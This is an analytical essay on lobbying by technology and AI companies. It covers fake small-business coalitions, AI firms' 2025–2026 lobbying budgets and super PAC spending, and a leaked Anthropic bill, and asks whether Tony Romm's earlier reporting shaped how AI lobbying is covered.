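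The council publicly listed Amazon, Facebook, Google and the payments company Square as members of its "Partner Council" and acknowledged their general support for its programmes. Not all its witnesses were anonymous. Myles Hagan, who owned a furniture business in South Carolina, said in a press release that he could not have found customers beyond the state without the platforms. He may have believed this. A business owner's support for Google can be sincere even if a Google-funded group finds the owner, arranges the quotation and sends it to Congress. But the group cannot honestly present a selection of satisfied owners as the view of small business in general.

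Many other allies had held their views long before the antitrust investigations began. In July 2020, Axios' *Big Tech marshals a right-leaning army of allies for antitrust fight* described a network of former regulators, think tanks and trade groups, most of them on the right. Tim Muris, a former Republican chairman of the FTC, had written an Amazon-funded paper opposing changes to antitrust doctrine. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank also on the list, replied that it had opposed government overreach since before the technology industry existed. Readers usually can't tell from a story that lists donors and recipients whether funding created an opinion or only amplified an existing one.

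The tax rules that let American Edge keep its donors secret also apply to nonprofits that campaign for antitrust enforcement, so a competitor of Google could fund attacks on Google without the public knowing. This is a reason to check who funds the companies' critics, but it does not weaken claims based on tax returns and official comments, which anyone can look up.

The most damaging evidence against 3C came from calls that Emily Birnbaum of Politico made in March 2022 to almost 200 businesses the council had claimed as members. Dozens told her they had never heard of it, according to Fight for the Future (2022), a campaign group that was organising support for the antitrust bills. CNBC published its own investigation the same week, and Techdirt's *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform* described the alliance as partly or entirely contrived. The calls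 do not support "entirely", because many of the other businesses may have been genuine members. But the council had told Congress that it spoke for its members, and a considerable number did not know they belonged.

Google has since recruited small businesses more directly. In April 2025 it emailed a list of business owners asking for help defeating a California bill that would have forced browsers such as its Chrome to protect personal data. One recipient, Navah Hopkins, lived in Rhode Island. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that the company organised the opposition to the bill without officially opposing it.

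## Coverage of AI companies' lobbying and what it owes to the earlier stories

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sixteen months after Romm left the technology beat, so other reporters did most of the reporting on the lobbying by AI companies that followed. Romm kept writing about corporate pressure on government, but usually in stories about public money.

### Romm's reporting after July 2021

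At the end of August 2021, Romm described a "massive lobbying blitz" against the Democrats' $3.5 trillion plan for health care, climate and social programmes, in a story that Common Dreams (2021) quoted at length. Drug makers, banks, oil companies, retailers and "tech titans" all opposed the plan, and the US Chamber of Commerce was assembling a coalition that might lobby Democratic lawmakers and run advertisements against them. The groups had barely started, so lobbying disclosure reports could not yet have shown what Romm found. Congress never passed the plan at that size, though a much smaller law in 2022 let Medicare negotiate some drug prices.

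A story from April 2024 has better evidence of what lobbying achieved. It covers efforts by AT&T, Charter, Comcast and Verizon to keep price rules out of a $42.5 billion federal programme to extend broadband. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted it without a byline as *Telecoms resist funding tied to prices*, but the Benton Institute's page of summaries, *Tony Romm*, lists it as Romm's.

When Congress wrote the law in 2021, internet providers lobbied for a clause that bars the government from regulating broadband rates. The Biden administration suggested in 2022 that plans for poorer customers on the new networks should cost no more than $30 a month, and left the details to the states. The companies then lobbied state broadband offices. Virginia proposed the $30 price but dropped it after AT&T hinted that it might sue. A lobbying group for Charter and Comcast told Michigan that price limits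 would be "heavy-handed". New York set a ceiling of $65, although Verizon had warned that caps could discourage companies from taking part.

This is closer to proof of influence than a spending total, because a reader can follow a rule from proposal to objection to withdrawal. It isn't conclusive, since Virginia's officials may have decided that AT&T was right about the law. In an interview for Marketplace's *Internet providers like AT&T and Verizon lobby against lower broadband prices* (2024), Romm said that the lobbying had worked in some places but that its final effect on the money remained to be seen. Almost all of the lobbying took place in state offices, which federal lobbying filings need not cover.

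In November 2024 the Post reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was moving to put Google under formal federal supervision, and that Google had fiercely resisted in months of secret talks. Reuters' *US regulator looks to put Google under federal supervision, Washington Post says* (2024) attributes the account to two people familiar with the discussions. Reuters credits the newspaper without naming a reporter, but Romm's beat by then included financial and technology regulators.

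The industry quickly objected in public. *CFPB Moves To Put Google Under Federal Supervision* (2024), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the plan an "eleventh-hour play" and said it had no legal basis. The bureau still issued its order, which covered Google's payments subsidiary. CCIA (2024), an older technology trade group, objected that the order rested on a product Google had already discontinued in the United States. The CFPB withdrew the order on 7 May 2025, but the Trump administration was running the bureau by then, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that Google's arguments had persuaded anyone.

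At The New York Times, Romm has written about AI as economic policy. AlterNet's *Trump admin moving ahead with economic agenda despite dire warnings* (2025) quotes a story of 24 December 2025 by Romm and Colby Smith on the administration's support for the industry. They wrote that the president and his aides had "showered its leading corporate backers with money and regulatory support", while economists worried about job losses and a possible crash. The story is the closest Romm is known to have come to covering AI lobbying at the Times, but it describes what the companies received from government rather than what they spent to influence it.

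### AI companies' lobbying budgets

The leading AI developers first asked Washington for rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2023 that AI could go "quite wrong" and that the company wanted to work with the government to prevent it. The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*, which has no connection to Romm, describes how technology companies changed course after Trump made AI dominance a priority.

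The companies' spending has since grown quickly from a low base. Most of the figures below come from two analyses by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2025, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the spring of 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
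|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | under $3.6 million | $1.97 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its two quarters add up to about $3.6 million, so its 2025 total was below that. Its $1.6 million in the first quarter was a record, as was OpenAI's $1 million in the same quarter (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, spent nearly eight times as much in 2025 as in 2024.

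Meta's $26.29 million in lobbying spending was a company record and 57 per cent more than Facebook reported for 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, it again outspent the other large technology companies, with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But Meta's total is a poor measure of AI lobbying because, according to Issue One, the company was also trying in 2026 to get legal immunity written into a Senate bill on children's online safety.

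Issue One's analysis is also inconsistent about its headline number for 2026, the $41.8 million spent by 11 companies and their trade groups. One line says they spent it between April and June, but the individual figures for those months add up to only about $21.5 million. The $41.8 million must therefore cover the first half of the year, as the analysis states elsewhere.

Some counts of AI lobbying include every industry with an interest in AI. According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), about one in four federal lobbyists worked on the subject in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' income from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. Sludge's count would include a hospital's lobbyist who asks about AI in medical devices, and Bloomberg's figure probably includes the full value of contracts that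 covered AI among several issues. Both numbers are better evidence that many industries were lobbying on AI than that AI companies had become powerful.

### Election money on both sides

The sums going into elections are far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave to super PACs and secretive nonprofits before the 2026 midterms. In February, Sludge reported war chests of $125 million for Leading the Future, $65 million for super PACs funded by Meta and $20 million for one funded by Anthropic. Sludge's figures total $210 million, perhaps because the two counts cover different donors and an announced war chest can include pledges.

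Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter rules, followed a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle calls that group a super PAC, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the recipient as a nonprofit associated with Public First and adds that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Public First Action still passed $3 million to a committee supporting a congressional candidate. The group may have used other donors' money for this, but a restricted gift of that size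 makes it easier to spend its other money on campaigns.

The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. Sledge analyzed election filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores in one Democratic House primary. That is almost four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

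The two sides spent fairly similar amounts, although the result looks like a victory for Leading the Future. Earle put spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups at $10 million, which would leave about $11 million on the other side if both counts cover the same spending. The candidates themselves could easily have mattered more than a difference of that size.

After the primaries, the networks pulled back. By 29 October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the largest network was spending modestly, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and the prospect of losing jobs to AI. The November results are a poor test of what the money can do, because a super PAC that backs the likely winner in a safe seat may gain a grateful member of Congress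 without changing who holds the seat.

### State laws and a leaked bill

Preempting state laws has been as important to AI companies as it was to the opponents of California's privacy law. States have taken the lead on AI safety, and TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, put avoiding a jumble of state laws at the top of its priorities for 2026. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) lists a national privacy standard among TechNet's other aims, so the industry was still seeking a federal privacy law more than six years after dozens of chief executives requested one in 2019.

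In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Issue One calls it a moratorium on AI regulation, which is too strong, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The order provided for a task force to challenge state laws in court. A lasting override would need an act of Congress.

A leaked bill then showed that a company asking for regulation could also want to preempt state laws. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential AI bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied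 that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Axios reported in July that Anthropic's lobbying filings for the spring listed AI safety standards among its issues. Politico's document showed the terms the company wanted, much as incorporation papers had given Romm details of American Edge.

### Whether Romm's stories set the frame

Some of the organisations in Romm's stories reappear in coverage of AI lobbying. Romm revealed the launch of American Edge in 2020. Transformer reported that the group, still funded by Meta, later flooded Facebook with advertisements against AI regulation. Its warning that strict rules would help China also spread well beyond the group. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign against strict safety rules that made the same argument, led by IBM and Meta with help from Nvidia and Andreessen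 Horowitz. A reporter who had read Romm's story would have recognised both the group and the argument.

Many of the groups involved have changed since Romm's earlier stories. The Internet Association, which campaigned against California's privacy law, shut down at the end of 2021. TechNet still exists, but it spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, less than a quarter of what Anthropic spent. Leading the Future and Public First are new. American Edge has survived, but that shows only that Meta still found it useful, which would be true even if nobody had read Romm's story.

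The AI coverage resembles Romm's earlier stories more closely in method. Axios wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly spent time in Washington a few years earlier and were now joining companies that spend millions a quarter. Romm had told nearly the same story about Facebook and Google in the 2020 spending analysis. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a third-quarter jump in lobbying spending to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation, the same explanation Romm gave for the earlier companies' spending.

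However, reporters could easily have arrived at this approach without Romm. The Axios and Semafor stories of April, July and October 2026 all appeared on the 21st, the day after the quarterly filing deadline. Reporters working that quickly from totals and lists of issues will tend to rank the companies and then ask what they were worried about. Bloomberg's reporters did the same with the same kind of filings in January 2020, and Public Citizen had published its own count of four technology companies' spending in 2019.

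An explicit acknowledgement of Romm's stories would be stronger evidence of their influence, but none has come to light. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, a report on AI lobbying, cites the group's own 2024 study and two OpenSecrets articles in its notes on earlier counts. Romm took most of his ten-year tally from the database of the same organisation, then called the Center for Responsive Politics. This shared source is a simpler explanation for the resemblance between the two counts than one having inspired the other. Newspapers seldom credit a rival's older work, so the lack of a citation does not prove that Romm had no influence. A full search of the notes in such reports might still find an acknowledgement.

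Writers on AI money more often compare it with other industries' spending. The Campaign Legal Center traces this style of election spending to cryptocurrency companies, and before them to oil and drug companies, which have spent on lobbying and campaigns for decades. Sledge identifies the model as Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* finds some of the same people as well as the same tactics, with particularly close ties to the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory.

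These accounts explain where the industry learned its tactics, not where reporters learned to cover them. They are still some evidence against the claim that Romm's reporting shaped coverage of AI lobbying. If the stories about Facebook and Google had shaped it, writers would probably cite American Edge first as a precedent, but they cite Fairshake.

The older frame also fits the AI companies poorly in several ways. Romm's stories usually had an industry on one side and lawmakers or consumer advocates with less money on the other. In the Bores race, AI money funded both sides. American Edge hid its donors, while Leading the Future boasts about the size of its funds and Anthropic announced its own gift. Lobbying budgets, the subject of the 2020 analysis, have become a smaller part of the story. Axios suggested in January 2026 that super PACs and donations to projects such as Trump's White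 House ballroom might achieve more than traditional lobbying, because the White House was making most AI policy. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both received seats on its AI advisory council, and lobbying filings don't list those seats as expenses.

Anthropic's support for regulation has a precedent in the privacy law that chief executives requested in 2019. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company can benefit from regulation because it hinders competitors. A reporter who assumes that companies act out of self-interest can therefore cover Anthropic much as Romm covered Facebook, but would have to suspect any company that supported a rule, whether the rule was good or bad. As with the 2019 privacy law, reporters had to ask how strong Anthropic's draft was and which state protections it would replace.
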